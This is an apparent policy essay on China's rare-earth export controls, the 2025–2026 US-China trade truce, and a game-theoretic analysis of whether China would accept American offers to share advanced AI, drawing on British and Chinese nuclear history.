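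The Canadian Trade Commissioner Service's *Navigating China's export control license application* describes the documents. A magnet seller's guide, Advanced Magnets' *Export License for Rare Earth Magnets, Dual-use Items*, covers the provincial stage. *China is restricting mineral exports. How does its export control system work?* (Jackson, 2025) gives the number of officials and cites industry sources who said that a licence took two to three months or longer. Some importers stopped buying from China because they considered the information about end users commercially sensitive.

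Approval delays were worst in the first year. In September 2025, European companies reported that China had approved only 19 of their 141 applications (Table.Media, *European companies still affected by export controls on rare earths*, 2025). By December, 40 percent of surveyed firms said approvals took longer than the official limit (Porylo, *China Export Controls Concerning*). The European Chamber (2026), which represents European companies in China, saw only marginal improvement by April 2026. Beijing has offered the European Union a "green channel" for faster approval, but Zhou (2026), a lawyer who advises European buyers, recommended that they keep planning for the standard wait.

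The export licensing procedure shows Beijing in detail which foreign companies depend on which materials. It also lets officials slow deliveries to one country or company without announcing anything, much as they restrain Nvidia purchases through meetings and verbal guidance.

### What the Busan truce suspended

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a one-year trade truce in Busan, South Korea, in late October 2025, and China then suspended some of its controls. MOFCOM's *商务部、海关总署公告 2025 年第 70 号* (2025) paused all six October announcements until 10 November 2026. The two tests for foreign-made goods, which were due to start on 1 December 2025, have therefore not taken effect. MOFCOM's *商务部公告 2025 年 72 号* (2025) paused only the second clause of the December 2024 notice, leaving in place the ban on supplying American military users.

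In November 2026 China extended both suspensions by two months. Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported the first extension, and VOA (2026) the second.

| Control | Covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024, first clause | Dual-use goods for American military users | In force |
| December 2024, second clause | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States; stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
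| April 2025 | Seven rare earths and their products, for all countries | In force |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, equipment, technology, battery materials, goods made abroad | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

American buyers of gallium and germanium still need ordinary export licences while the ban is suspended. If the two governments reach no further agreement, the rules on foreign-made goods will take effect on 11 January, the date recorded in Global Trade Alert's *Government announces export controls for foreign entities on rare earths*.

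### How far exports have recovered

China's total rare-earth exports recovered quickly from their collapse in April and May 2025, reaching 62,585 tonnes for the year, the most since 2014, according to SunSirs (2026), a Chinese commodity-data company. In the first ten months of 2026, the tonnage fell 8.7 percent from a year earlier while its value rose 46.4 percent, according to customs data in ANI's *China's rare earth export value surges 46.4 pc* (2026). The average price per tonne therefore rose about 60 percent.

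China's magnet exports differ widely between customers. *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that China exported a record quantity of magnets in the first half of 2026, but held back supplies to the United States and restricted those to Japan. Magnet shipments to the United States fell to 512 tonnes in August, 13 percent less than a year earlier, according to *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (MiningMX, 2026).

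Yttrium is the scarcest of the controlled metals. In *Yttrium’s 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen*, Kern (2026) reported that Chinese exports of its oxide were about two-fifths of their 2023–2024 average. A tonne cost about $1.15 million in Europe and $9,144 in China. Japan received 4 tonnes in September 2026, down from 51 a year earlier.

The American government says China has not kept its side of the truce. On 6 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told China's chief negotiator, He Lifeng, to carry out its rare-earth commitments immediately, according to The Business Times' *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026). But the suspension never covered the April licensing rules, and China has not published any promise about quantities. Beijing can therefore comply with its own notices while American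 buyers face shortages.

### What Beijing gained

The Busan deal capped Trump's second-term tariffs on Chinese goods at about 20 percent. Washington also agreed to suspend its "50 Percent Rule", which extended the export blacklist to any company majority-owned by a listed firm, according to *Rare Earth Truce* (2026) in the investment newsletter Fat Tail Daily. When the two sides extended the truce in November 2026, the United States suspended action against China's shipping industry and renewed 178 tariff exemptions for Chinese goods, The National reported. China in turn promised to buy American soybeans and other farm products.

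The 50 Percent Rule was ten days old when China issued its October controls. The controls included a matching provision, under which Beijing would normally refuse exports to companies at least half owned by a firm on its lists. Suspending both measures returned the two countries roughly to where they had been in September 2025, so China's clearest gains were the tariff cap and the relief for its shipping industry. The October escalation showed that Beijing could make Washington withdraw a new export control, but it did not remove any of the older ones.

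The published terms of the Busan deal did not include access to chips. Notice 46 was China's response to the American controls of December 2024. Beijing suspended most of it at Busan while Washington kept those controls, which was a poor exchange if chips were Beijing's main demand.

Chips may have been an unstated part of the bargaining earlier that year. Lutnick linked the resumption of H20 sales to deliveries of Chinese magnets, though Beijing denied any such deal. Even if he was right, China only regained access to a chip that Washington had barred after the April controls began, and Beijing is unlikely to have used its best leverage to get a chip that it then told companies to avoid. The truce may also have helped persuade Washington to approve the H200 that December, though it gave other reasons.

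The countermeasure also failed to stop the American rule of November 2026 on data centres abroad. Three days after the rule came out, Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Beijing had just threatened countermeasures, and its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to end the following week. Beijing extended the suspension instead of letting the ban return. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that China needed to stop the spiral of export controls and that Trump was "Xi's best option" for doing so. In her view, Beijing was protecting its relationship with the president from officials who wanted tighter controls.

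The choice suggests that Beijing values the truce more than access to rented chips, at least for now. It may also think that a new ban would lead to more chip controls without getting this one lifted.

### A bargaining tool or a lasting system

If Beijing uses its controls to win concessions, it still wants something from Washington, whereas a permanent licensing system would probably mean it is preparing for a long conflict. The short extensions support the first explanation. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA that the second extension roughly matched the end of the tariff deal and lasted only two months. Small extensions let Beijing keep the threat available for the next round of talks, and it can drop them one at a time.

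Some American companies have also noticed bargaining over individual licences. In a small survey by the US-China Business Council (2026), 27 percent of respondents linked slow American export licences to Chinese retaliation in their industry, including in rare-earth approvals.

The legal record supports the second explanation. China passed an export control law in 2020, and the State Council issued detailed rules for dual-use goods in the autumn of 2024, before Trump returned to office. Those rules already included the article that later allowed China to control foreign-made goods. The IEA found that the number of mineral customs codes under Chinese export controls had tripled since 2023. The April 2025 licences apply to countries that have no dispute with China over chips. China has since tightened controls on Japan, in January 2026, and denied permits to 14 European companies, in July,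 according to S&P Global's *China bans rare earth exports to 14 European companies* (2026).

Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, wrote in October 2025 that the new rules both responded to recent American restrictions and helped complete China's own control system. Beijing's later actions fit this view, since it gave up rules that had barely started but kept the April licensing, which was already working. A permanent licensing office also helps Beijing bargain, because officials can speed up or slow down deliveries to suit the talks. The controls therefore show that Beijing expects a long rivalry but still wants concessions.

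Beijing appears unwilling to bargain over one part of its export controls, the ban on supplying American military users, which it has never suspended. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes preventing the re-export of minerals for military use as an official priority. It also reports that Beijing has pressed foreign companies not to sell products containing Chinese rare earths to American defence contractors. The ban resembles Washington's refusal to sell China its best chips, and neither government has offered to trade its own restriction for the other's.

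A lasting conflict does not have to mean permanent exclusion from Western AI. Under the insurance reading, Beijing would hold the threat of restricting mineral exports in reserve to lower p, the chance of losing access. If the threat lowered p from 0.25 to 0.15, p would fall below the illustrative threshold of 0.2, and China would no longer need to build its own chips for safety. Beijing has kept building them, so it either doubts that the threat will prevent a cut-off, as the November 2026 rule gives it reason to, or wants a chip industry for other reasons.

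The 10 January deadline may be more informative. On 20 November Greer said the two sides had agreed no extension beyond that date and that shipments would have to rise first, according to EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026). If Beijing asks for looser chip rules in return for more rare earths, that would be good evidence that it still hopes for access. If it asks only for lower tariffs, it becomes more plausible that it expects permanent exclusion, though it might just think that looser chip rules are out of reach in these talks.

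### How long the leverage will last

Every use of the controls gives foreign buyers a reason to find other suppliers. In a survey of European companies, 32 percent were looking for other sources and 36 percent planned to develop capacity outside China, according to Daily Sabah's *EU firms look for new suppliers amid China's export checks* (2025). The insurance model applies to foreign buyers as well as to Beijing. The IEA calls the extra cost of non-Chinese supply a "mineral security premium", a form of insurance against a cut-off.

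New American projects and higher output in Malaysia made rare-earth refining only slightly less concentrated in 2025. The IEA expects existing plants outside China, even after planned expansions, to meet only about a quarter of other countries' demand for refined magnet rare earths in 2035 and well under a fifth of their demand for magnets. New projects would narrow these gaps but not close them. Three American companies each plan a plant to make 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year. Together, the plants would make magnets at about five times the rate the United States imported them from China in August, but they would still need refined metal, and yttrium from the Australian company Lynas is not due until 2028.

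China's export controls help foreign refiners compete by raising prices outside China. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told S&P Global that Chinese refined compounds were five to six times cheaper than Western ones. In April 2026 dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, which brings a Western refinery closer to covering its costs. But investors know that Beijing could lower foreign prices again by issuing more licences, so governments have to guarantee prices or provide capital. Advanced economies committed about $65 billion to critical minerals in 2025, though companies have not yet received much of it.

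A stockpile would provide quicker protection. The IEA estimates that holding a year's worth of the magnet rare earths and magnets that other countries import from China would cost about $200 million a year. The stockpile would be hard to fill, however, because Beijing decides how much leaves the country and asks who will use it. USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026) lists 450 tons of neodymium magnets among the American government's possible purchases for its 2025 stockpile, less than the country imports from China in a month.

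The Pentagon still relies on Chinese minerals. In July 2026, Trump ordered it to stop granting most waivers for them from 1 January, but officials have told contractors that waivers will continue in urgent cases, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Freedom Bunker's *Pentagon Quietly Tells Contractors Chinese Minerals Are Still Welcome* (2026). Suppliers had warned that they could not deliver missiles and engines with only domestic and allied materials.

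Japan has had the longest time to prepare. After China restricted exports in 2010, Japanese policy helped cut the country's total demand for rare earths by 30 percent. Yet in October 2026 Japan was reportedly months from running out of yttrium. Clayton and colleagues expect early gains from an alternative supply, but those gains have to be made separately for each metal, because reducing China's overall share of refining does little to help a buyer who needs yttrium.

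Other countries may still end their dependence on Chinese rare earths before China ends its dependence on foreign chips, if they invest enough. The IEA estimates that diversifying the magnet supply chain would cost about $60 billion over ten years, well under half of what the Chinese state invested in chips between 2014 and 2024. Beijing's leverage is therefore probably near its peak, and China will still lack leading chips of its own for much of the time that leverage lasts. If Beijing wanted to trade minerals for chips, it would have reason to do so within the next few years.

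## What an offer to share AI would have to beat

Trading minerals for chips would be a small version of a bargain that several American writers on AI have proposed, in which the country that leads in AI gives a rival access to AI systems, computing power or their benefits. In return, the rival gives up something, usually its own attempt to get ahead. China would compare such an offer with its outside option, meaning what it would get by refusing and carrying on alone. A domestic chip industry improves that option, so it should make every offer harder to accept, but whether it does depends on what China would have left if the leader broke its promise.

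### Proposals to share advanced AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed the best-known deal of this kind in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give its first owner a military advantage large enough to defeat even a nuclear deterrent. He wants the United States and its allies to build a lead of about two years. Once "it becomes clear that the US will decisively win", the United States would offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with China and not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. Aschenbrenner thinks China would agree because it would have no other option. He also hopes the offer would prevent a standoff or a last-minute attack on American AI projects.

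He considers an early arms control treaty fanciful because, if a lead of a few months could be decisive, each side would fear the other was secretly racing ahead, and the treaty would collapse. A comfortable lead would also let the United States slow down for safety, for example by spending six months on checks during the most dangerous period. His precedent is nuclear power, where Washington helped other countries with peaceful uses in return for a promise not to build weapons.

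Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a related strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, slow its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment, and use AI to gain military superiority. It would share the benefits with a widening group of countries that supported it, until even its worst adversaries were better off accepting the same terms than competing. The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns on the risks of AI, writes in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that Amodei and the RAND Corporation call this strategy the "entente". He thinks it goes against American interests whatever one's view of China, mainly because nobody yet knows how to control the AI that the winner of the race would build.

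In both plans, exclusion comes before sharing. China would have years of reason to build its own chips before it received an offer, and it might not see that offer as generous. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, which praises Amodei's essay, says the future it imagines may include "the long-term hegemony of Western democracies". A Chinese official who read the essay the same way would expect the terms to get worse once China had agreed to stop competing.

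Other proposals put sharing nearer the start. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes a coalition, probably led by the United States, whose members regulate AI at home and keep its most harmful forms from spreading. Members receive a share of AI's benefits, partly to make up for the cost of regulation. Later work on benefit sharing applies the idea to rivals. For instance, Washington might give AI systems useful mainly for defence to a rival that stopped its riskiest development and did not steal American models.

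This work distinguishes sharing benefits, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from sharing power, which makes the recipient much stronger relative to the giver. The line is blurred, because a very large payment that nobody can take back also makes a country stronger. But a government that gave up its own advanced AI programme would be giving up power, so it would probably want power in return.

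### What a leader could share

The ways of sharing AI differ most in how easily the leader could stop.

| What the leader shares | What China would receive | How the leader could go back on it | Effect on Chinese chipmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Accelerators in Chinese data centres | Stop further sales; delivered chips keep working | Takes some of their orders |
| Hosted use | Answers from a leading model on the leader's servers | Switch it off at once | Reduces demand for chips to run Chinese models |
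| Model weights | A copy of the model itself | Withhold later versions | Creates demand for chips to run the copy |
| Money or products | Payments, medicines or energy technology | Stop future transfers | Little |
| A say in decisions | A part in safety tests, or a vote on how the leader uses its AI | Ignore the advice or withdraw the vote | None directly |

Hosted use would suit the leader best. The leader could offer a model one to three generations behind its newest, monitor how China used it, block dangerous requests and limit its speed. For the same reasons, Beijing would be unlikely to give up much for hosted access. In 2025 Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia over the possibility that someone could disable its chips from abroad, and whoever runs a hosted model can certainly disable it.

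Model weights have the opposite problem. Once China had a copy, Washington could not get it back or control what Chinese engineers did with it. But models go out of date quickly, so a single copy might be worth little in a few years unless the leader kept sharing new ones. By contrast, China would still know how to make a shared medicine if the two governments fell out.

Washington's present policy is odd from this point of view. Since November 2026 it has restricted rented computing power, the form of access it can most easily end, while still allowing sales of the H200, which it cannot take back. This is partly because some of the rented chips are newer than the H200.

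### When accepting pays

Let S be the value to China of an offer that the leader keeps, and R the value if the leader breaks its promise after China has accepted. Let O be the outside option, and q the chance, in Beijing's judgment, that the leader keeps its promise. Accepting is worth qS + (1 − q)R on average, while refusing is worth O. Accepting is better when

q > (O − R) / (S − R)

The fraction is what China would lose by trusting a leader that cheats, divided by how much it matters to China whether the leader cheats.

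Suppose S = 100 in arbitrary units, and the offer requires China to close its advanced chip industry. If the leader broke its promise, China would have neither foreign technology nor its own, so let R = 10. With a weak industry, China's outside option O might be worth 30, and it should accept the offer if q exceeds 20/90, or about 0.22. If the industry improved until O was 60, q would have to exceed 50/90, or about 0.56. If Beijing thought the promise had a 40 percent chance of lasting, it should therefore accept the offer before the improvement but not after.

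If China could keep its industry, a broken promise would hurt it much less. It might lose some time and some customers. If that made R 55, against an outside option of 60, Beijing would need a q of only 5/45, or about 0.11.

Most promises about AI would have to last for years, so the table below also converts each q into a yearly risk that the promise is broken. For example, if the leader had a 6 percent chance of breaking its promise in any year, the chance that the promise lasted ten years would be about 0.54. The conversion slightly understates the value of the offers, because it counts a promise broken in the ninth year as if China had gained nothing. S is 100 in every row.

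| What the offer asks | O | R | Required q | Highest acceptable risk of a break each year, over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a weak chip industry | 30 | 10 | 0.22 | 14% |
| Close a strong chip industry | 60 | 10 | 0.56 | 6% |
| Close a strong chip industry after receiving chips worth 20 | 60 | 30 | 0.43 | 8% |
| Keep the factories but halt the largest training runs | 60 | 40 | 0.33 | 10% |
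| Keep everything | 60 | 55 | 0.11 | 20% |

The United States will hold three presidential elections in the next ten years, and it barred and then permitted sales of the H20 chip to China within three months. Beijing therefore seems unlikely to put the yearly risk of a reversal as low as 6 percent. Some existing arrangements might keep the risk to 20 percent.

### Does self-reliance help or hurt?

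On these numbers, self-reliance makes offers that require China to give it up less attractive to China, and it can make other offers more attractive. The second effect depends on whether the industry could survive foreign competition. Suppose the leader offered unlimited chips while China's industry was still weak, and let China keep its factories. Chinese AI companies would buy Nvidia's chips, and Huawei would lose the orders it needed to improve. If the leader later stopped selling, China would be little better off than if it had agreed to close the industry, and the required q would be about 0.22 again. A stronger industry would keep enough customers to recover, which is why R is 55 in the last row.

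If the industry would lose only 5 units whether it was weak or strong, strength would be a slight disadvantage. The required q would be 5/75, or about 0.07, for the weak industry and 0.11 for the strong one, because a country with good chips of its own has less to gain from a deal. Self-reliance therefore makes an offer easier to accept only if it limits the damage from a broken promise by enough to outweigh the smaller gain. Beijing may have another reason to ration the H200 now, which is to make its chipmakers strong enough that it could safely accept a larger supply later, though no Chinese official has said so.

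China's lack of computing power would also make an offer more attractive. If access to leading AI became twice as valuable, S would be 200. With O still at 60 and R at 10, the required q would fall from 0.56 to 50/190, or about 0.26. The shortage could offset much of what China's chip industry adds to its outside option.

Beijing may value its outside option more highly than foreigners do. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted a summit on AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. The partnerships do not supply China with chips, but they give it customers and a leading role, which it would partly give up by joining an American coalition. State media would probably say China was ahead whether or not it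 was. But if the leadership believes it, its O could be well above an estimate based on chip production.

Chinese chipmakers would also resist some deals that were good for the country. Suppose their losses and their influence in Beijing lowered the value of accepting by 20. Even an offer that let China keep everything would then need a q of (60 + 20 − 55)/45, or 0.56, the same as for the demand to close a strong industry. Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek, which want Nvidia's chips, would push Beijing to accept.

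The most serious objection comes from the United States, as the leader. An offer that let China keep everything would be easy to accept but might achieve nothing for the United States. Aschenbrenner wants a deal to stop dangerous AI from spreading, and that purpose would be defeated if China went on building superintelligence with American help. President Trump put it more bluntly at the September 2026 summit, where he claimed a lead of one to two years and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

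A compromise might let China keep its chip factories and go on running ordinary AI services if it agreed to halt the most dangerous use of chips, training runs above a certain size. If the leader broke its promise, China could resume training within months, whereas rebuilding a closed chip industry would take many years. In the table, this offer has an R of 40 and a required q of 0.33. The leader would need to check that the large runs had stopped, which is much harder with thousands of Chinese-made chips than with rented ones whose operator keeps records.

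A large enough American lead could make all this irrelevant, because China's outside option would be nearly worthless. If O fell to 12 while R was 10, China should accept any promise with a q above 2/90, or about 0.02. Aschenbrenner's plan relies on such a lead. But he also argues that China has a clear path to competing, since it can make 7-nanometre chips, build power stations faster than the United States and steal American algorithms or finished models. If he is right, there may never be a point when everyone can see that the United States will win. China's chip factories have progressed more slowly than he thought possible, though he called the quantity of chips they could make a critical open question.

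### The commitment problem

The acceptance condition takes q as given, but q depends on what the leader would gain by cheating. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained how two governments can fail to make a deal that both would prefer to a conflict. One of them may expect to grow stronger, and it cannot guarantee that it won't later use that strength to demand better terms. Knowing this, the other may prefer to fight or refuse the deal while it still can. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It can arise even when both sides are sincere, because a promise made today does not control what a stronger government will want in ten years.

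Fearon also used it to explain why governments refuse apparently small concessions. In 1939 Finland refused a Soviet demand for some small islands, partly because the Finns feared that Stalin would use the advantage to press for more. A chip industry is a similar asset for China, since it earns money and also lets China turn down later demands. If China gave up the industry in return for access to American AI, it would have less to bargain with the next time the two sides disagreed about the terms. This is why R is so low in the offers that require closing the industry.

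The problem is worst in the situation that Aschenbrenner expects. A country with a decisive military lead could withdraw the shared benefits without fearing retaliation, and it could break its promise not to interfere in China's affairs just as easily. That promise would have to hold indefinitely, through every change of president. Beijing might reasonably put q at 0.05. Accepting would then be worth 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 10 = 14.5, still more than an outside option of 12. China would take the deal, but only because it would lose so little if the promises were broken.

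But China would anticipate this before the lead became decisive. If continuing to race was worth 30 at that point, China would prefer it to waiting for a deal worth 14.5. To persuade China to stop early, the leader would have to raise q above 0.22 in advance, even though nobody could enforce its promise later. China could therefore accept a late offer that had done nothing to prevent the race. A late offer could also encourage the last-minute sabotage that Aschenbrenner wants to avoid, since a government that expects to become helpless has the most reason to act just before that happens. Copeland's theory of trade expectations predicts the same of a state that foresees losing its trade.

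China can make the promise more credible for now, because a leader keeps its word when it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. China could use rare-earth controls to harm the United States if it broke the deal, and this leverage is probably near its peak. A deal made in the next few years would thus be better protected than the same deal made in the mid-2030s, unless AI helped the United States find substitutes sooner. Washington faces a similar problem, because if China received model weights or chips at the start, only the prospect of losing later benefits would keep it from resuming secret training runs.

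### Blackwell chips "in two years or three years"

No government has made China an offer like Aschenbrenner's or Amodei's. The nearest thing is a remark by Trump about Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remain barred from China. During his visit to Shenzhen in November 2026, he told Fox News that he would approve sales of the chips "in two years or three years", when newer ones had replaced them. The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* points out that his term ends in January 2029. A two-year wait would leave him about two months to approve the sales, and a three-year wait would leave the decision to his successor.

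Congress might narrow this further. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill from the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, would stop Nvidia from selling Blackwells to China for at least 18 months. In November it was in the final negotiations over the annual defence bill, which usually passes in December. If it became law then, the ban would last until at least mid-2028.

The chips would also be worth less to China by then. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 970 in 2028, with memory almost twice as fast as that of Nvidia's B300, the strongest Blackwell. Huawei's 2025 roadmap gave the 970 only about 60 percent of the B300's speed at FP4, but the 2026 version puts the two about level. A Blackwell might therefore still do arithmetic much faster than a new Chinese chip, or hardly any faster. Either way, China would gain from the number of chips Nvidia could supply. Trump said that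 Blackwells would be obsolete within a year, so it is hard to explain making China wait two or three years for them as generosity.

Ten days later Trump seemed to take the remark back. When a reporter asked whether China should have access to Blackwell products, he answered "No, not to Blackwell", according to Business Standard's *Without Jensen, it wouldn't be the same company*. He may have meant only that China should not have them yet. His position had already shifted several times. In August 2025 he suggested he might allow China a weaker Blackwell, and in November he said nobody outside the United States would get the most advanced chips. Nvidia had just announced it would ship 260,000 Blackwells to South Korea, according to Quartz's *Trump says Nvidia can't sell China its best AI chips*.

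Around 1 December Trump also said he understood the argument that denying chips to China makes it build its own, according to TVN24's *Trump tłumaczy swoje naciski w sprawie powrotu szefa Nvidii*. He attributed the argument to Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia's board had reinstated as chief executive on 23 November. A Chinese planner could use these statements to support almost any forecast, so it would be safest to ignore them.

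The Blackwell remark is unusual under the acceptance condition because it came with no demands. China would give up nothing by waiting to see whether the sales happened, so it would not need to trust Trump. For the same reason, Beijing would have no incentive to slow its own industry in the meantime.

On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" for the H200 and attributed it to China's effort to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). But most of the shortfall comes from Beijing's limits, so it is better evidence of how the government views American supply than of how Chinese companies do.

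### The AI agreements of 2026

The two governments have made more progress on AI safety than on access to AI. When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and Xi agreed to open the first AI talks under his administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). At their second meeting, in Washington in late September, they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

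Neither side was offering to share the technology. Before the September meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. At the White House, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The dialogue's description includes the word "benefits", which leaves room to discuss sharing later, but no published term goes beyond exchanging views.

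Bessent said that at the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. On the incident channel, the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed only in principle to explore a way of notifying each other, and that its scope was still unclear. The Chinese account of the meeting called for coordination on safety and did not mention chips, although Beijing had condemned the new American rule two days earlier. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told the newspaper that the omission was unsurprising, because Beijing was concentrating on the overall direction of the relationship.

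These agreements are easy to accept because neither country gives up anything it would need if the other cheated. If Washington failed to report an incident, China would be about as well off as it was without the channel, so R is close to O. The agreements don't show that either government would trust the other with something larger, but they could help a later offer by creating a record of promises kept. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that success would depend on whether officials could turn the leaders' agreements into working arrangements. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where the tariff truce will probably take up much of their time.

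### Terms that China might accept

An offer has the best chance if the leader delivers something valuable before China gives anything up. Early delivery raises R, because China keeps what it has received if the deal fails. Chips worth 20 units would lower the q needed to close a strong industry from 0.56 to 0.43. If China could also keep its factories, the same delivery would raise R from 55 to 75, above the outside option, so China should accept even if it didn't trust the leader at all.

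The leader could split the rest into stages. This would give it a reason to keep its promise at each stage, since cheating would end the remaining exchanges, so China might put q higher than it would for a single large trade. The required q would still be 0.56, because splitting the deal does not change the ratio of loss to gain. If the whole exchange puts 50 units at risk for a possible gain of 40, each of ten equal stages risks 5 for a gain of 4. The leader's incentive to keep its promise weakens towards the last stage, and it could disappear suddenly if the leader gained a decisive advantage partway through.

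Making the offer hard to revoke is more difficult, because an American president can change most export rules without Congress. A law permitting sales of a named chip for a fixed number of years would be harder to reverse than a licence. A treaty would need the Senate's approval, although presidents have withdrawn from treaties. The two governments could also deposit money or goods with a third country, which would hand one side's deposit to the other if the first broke the agreement. China could deposit rare-earth metals and the United States accelerators, since each government wants what the other controls.

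The leader would still want a way to punish a Chinese breach, and an irrevocable offer would remove it. One answer is to make early deliveries permanent and later ones conditional on inspections. Chips that the United States could disable remotely would give it more control, but Beijing already distrusts Nvidia's products over that possibility.

An offer would also have to let China keep a viable chip industry. Getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, as Lutnick hopes to do, would defeat this purpose, because they would have no protection if Washington changed its mind about supplying them. Washington could accept a quota that reserved part of the Chinese market for domestic chips, as Beijing has considered imposing on H200 buyers. The quota would limit Nvidia's sales but give Beijing less reason to fear the remaining sales. It would conflict with the aim of keeping China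 from making its own chips, which the Bureau of Industry and Security described in 2024 as one of its main objectives.

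## Earlier cases of exclusion followed by an offer

Britain, China and India each lost access to an important technology, built their own, and later had some chance of sharing again. This happened to China twice, with nuclear weapons and with satellite navigation. These cases are some guide to how a country with its own programme treats a promise of foreign supply.

### Britain and the American bomb

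In 1943 Britain merged its atomic bomb project into the larger, American-led Manhattan Project under an agreement between Churchill and Roosevelt. Congress ended the collaboration in 1946 with the McMahon Act, which made it illegal to share nuclear secrets with other countries. Few members of Congress knew about the secret wartime agreement. The British government decided in 1947 to build a bomb alone and tested one in October 1952, according to the UK Government's *The History of the UK's Nuclear Weapons Programme*. Britain exploded its first hydrogen bombs, which are far more powerful than atomic bombs, in 1957 and 1958.

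American officials believed that Britain wanted to be able to strike the Soviet Union if its ally, the United States, did not come to its aid, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

On 2 July 1958 Congress amended the law, and the next day the United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which restored sharing. The amended law, printed in the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, lets the president share weapon designs only with a country that has already made "substantial progress" on its own weapons. Britain was the only ally that qualified, so it got the offer because of its own weapons programme. The timing probably owed more to the Soviet launch of the first satellite in October 1957, which had alarmed Washington.

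Britain still had to make its own bombs under the agreement. After a member complained about the expense of duplicating production, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told Parliament in July 1958 that American law barred the transfer of complete weapons or their nuclear parts (Hansard, *United Kingdom and USA Atomic Energy*). Britain built American designs in its own factories, and by 1961 its air force had a British-made version of an American hydrogen bomb.

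Britain became more dependent on American missiles. In 1960 it cancelled its Blue Streak missile, which had cost about £60 million, mainly because a surprise attack could destroy the silos. In 1961 it stopped developing a second missile, Blue Steel, to join the American Skybolt programme. The Kennedy administration cancelled Skybolt the next year because of delays and rising costs, leaving Britain with no replacement under development. At talks that December, a British speaker, apparently Macmillan, recalled that many people thought the McMahon Act had been harsh on Britain (National Security Archive, 1962). Kennedy agreed to supply Polaris missiles for British submarines, and Britain designed and built the warheads.

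British officials continued to worry that the United States would cut them off. *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) describes a 1987 memo warning the defence secretary that the flow of information was "very much dependent on a US assessment of UK credibility". According to the memo, the United States had withdrawn all but basic technical support between 1963 and 1971, when Britain did little testing. In 2024 the two governments agreed to remove the agreement's expiry date.

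Britain's warhead programme has survived for 68 years, but its long-range missile programme has not, so even a deal that lets a country keep its industry can weaken part of that industry.

### China and the Soviet bomb

From 1954 the Soviet Union helped China with nuclear research for peaceful purposes. According to *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), a historical study based on Chinese and Russian archives, Mao Zedong meant from the start to use that help as the basis for weapons. In October 1957 Moscow also promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb, with blueprints. Shen and Xia think the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was rewarding Mao for supporting him against rivals in Moscow.

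The promise lasted 20 months. In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the government in Taiwan, without consulting Moscow, and Khrushchev began to fear that Mao was too reckless to have the bomb. China and the Soviet Union also quarrelled over an unexploded American missile that had landed in China. When the Chinese finally handed it over, its most valuable sensor was missing. By then Khrushchev was secure at home and needed Mao less. The model bomb reportedly sat for months in sealed railway cars because nobody gave the order to send it.

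On 20 June 1959 the Communist Party of the Soviet Union (1959) wrote to Beijing that it would not hand over the model atomic bomb for now. It argued that Western governments might wreck the Geneva talks on banning nuclear tests if they learned of the transfer, and that China would not need the designs for at least two years anyway. Moscow promised to defend China with Soviet nuclear weapons in the meantime. Like hosted use of an AI model, that protection would have stayed under the supplier's control.

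Moscow had agreed to help China build 30 nuclear industrial projects, but the last Soviet nuclear specialists left in August 1960, taking important blueprints with them. Only nine projects were complete that September, and another nine had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment. China had already decided to carry on alone and had allowed itself eight years. It named its bomb project 596, after the Soviet refusal of June 1959, and workers wore badges with the number, according to the Nuclear Museum. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, a little over five years after the refusal.

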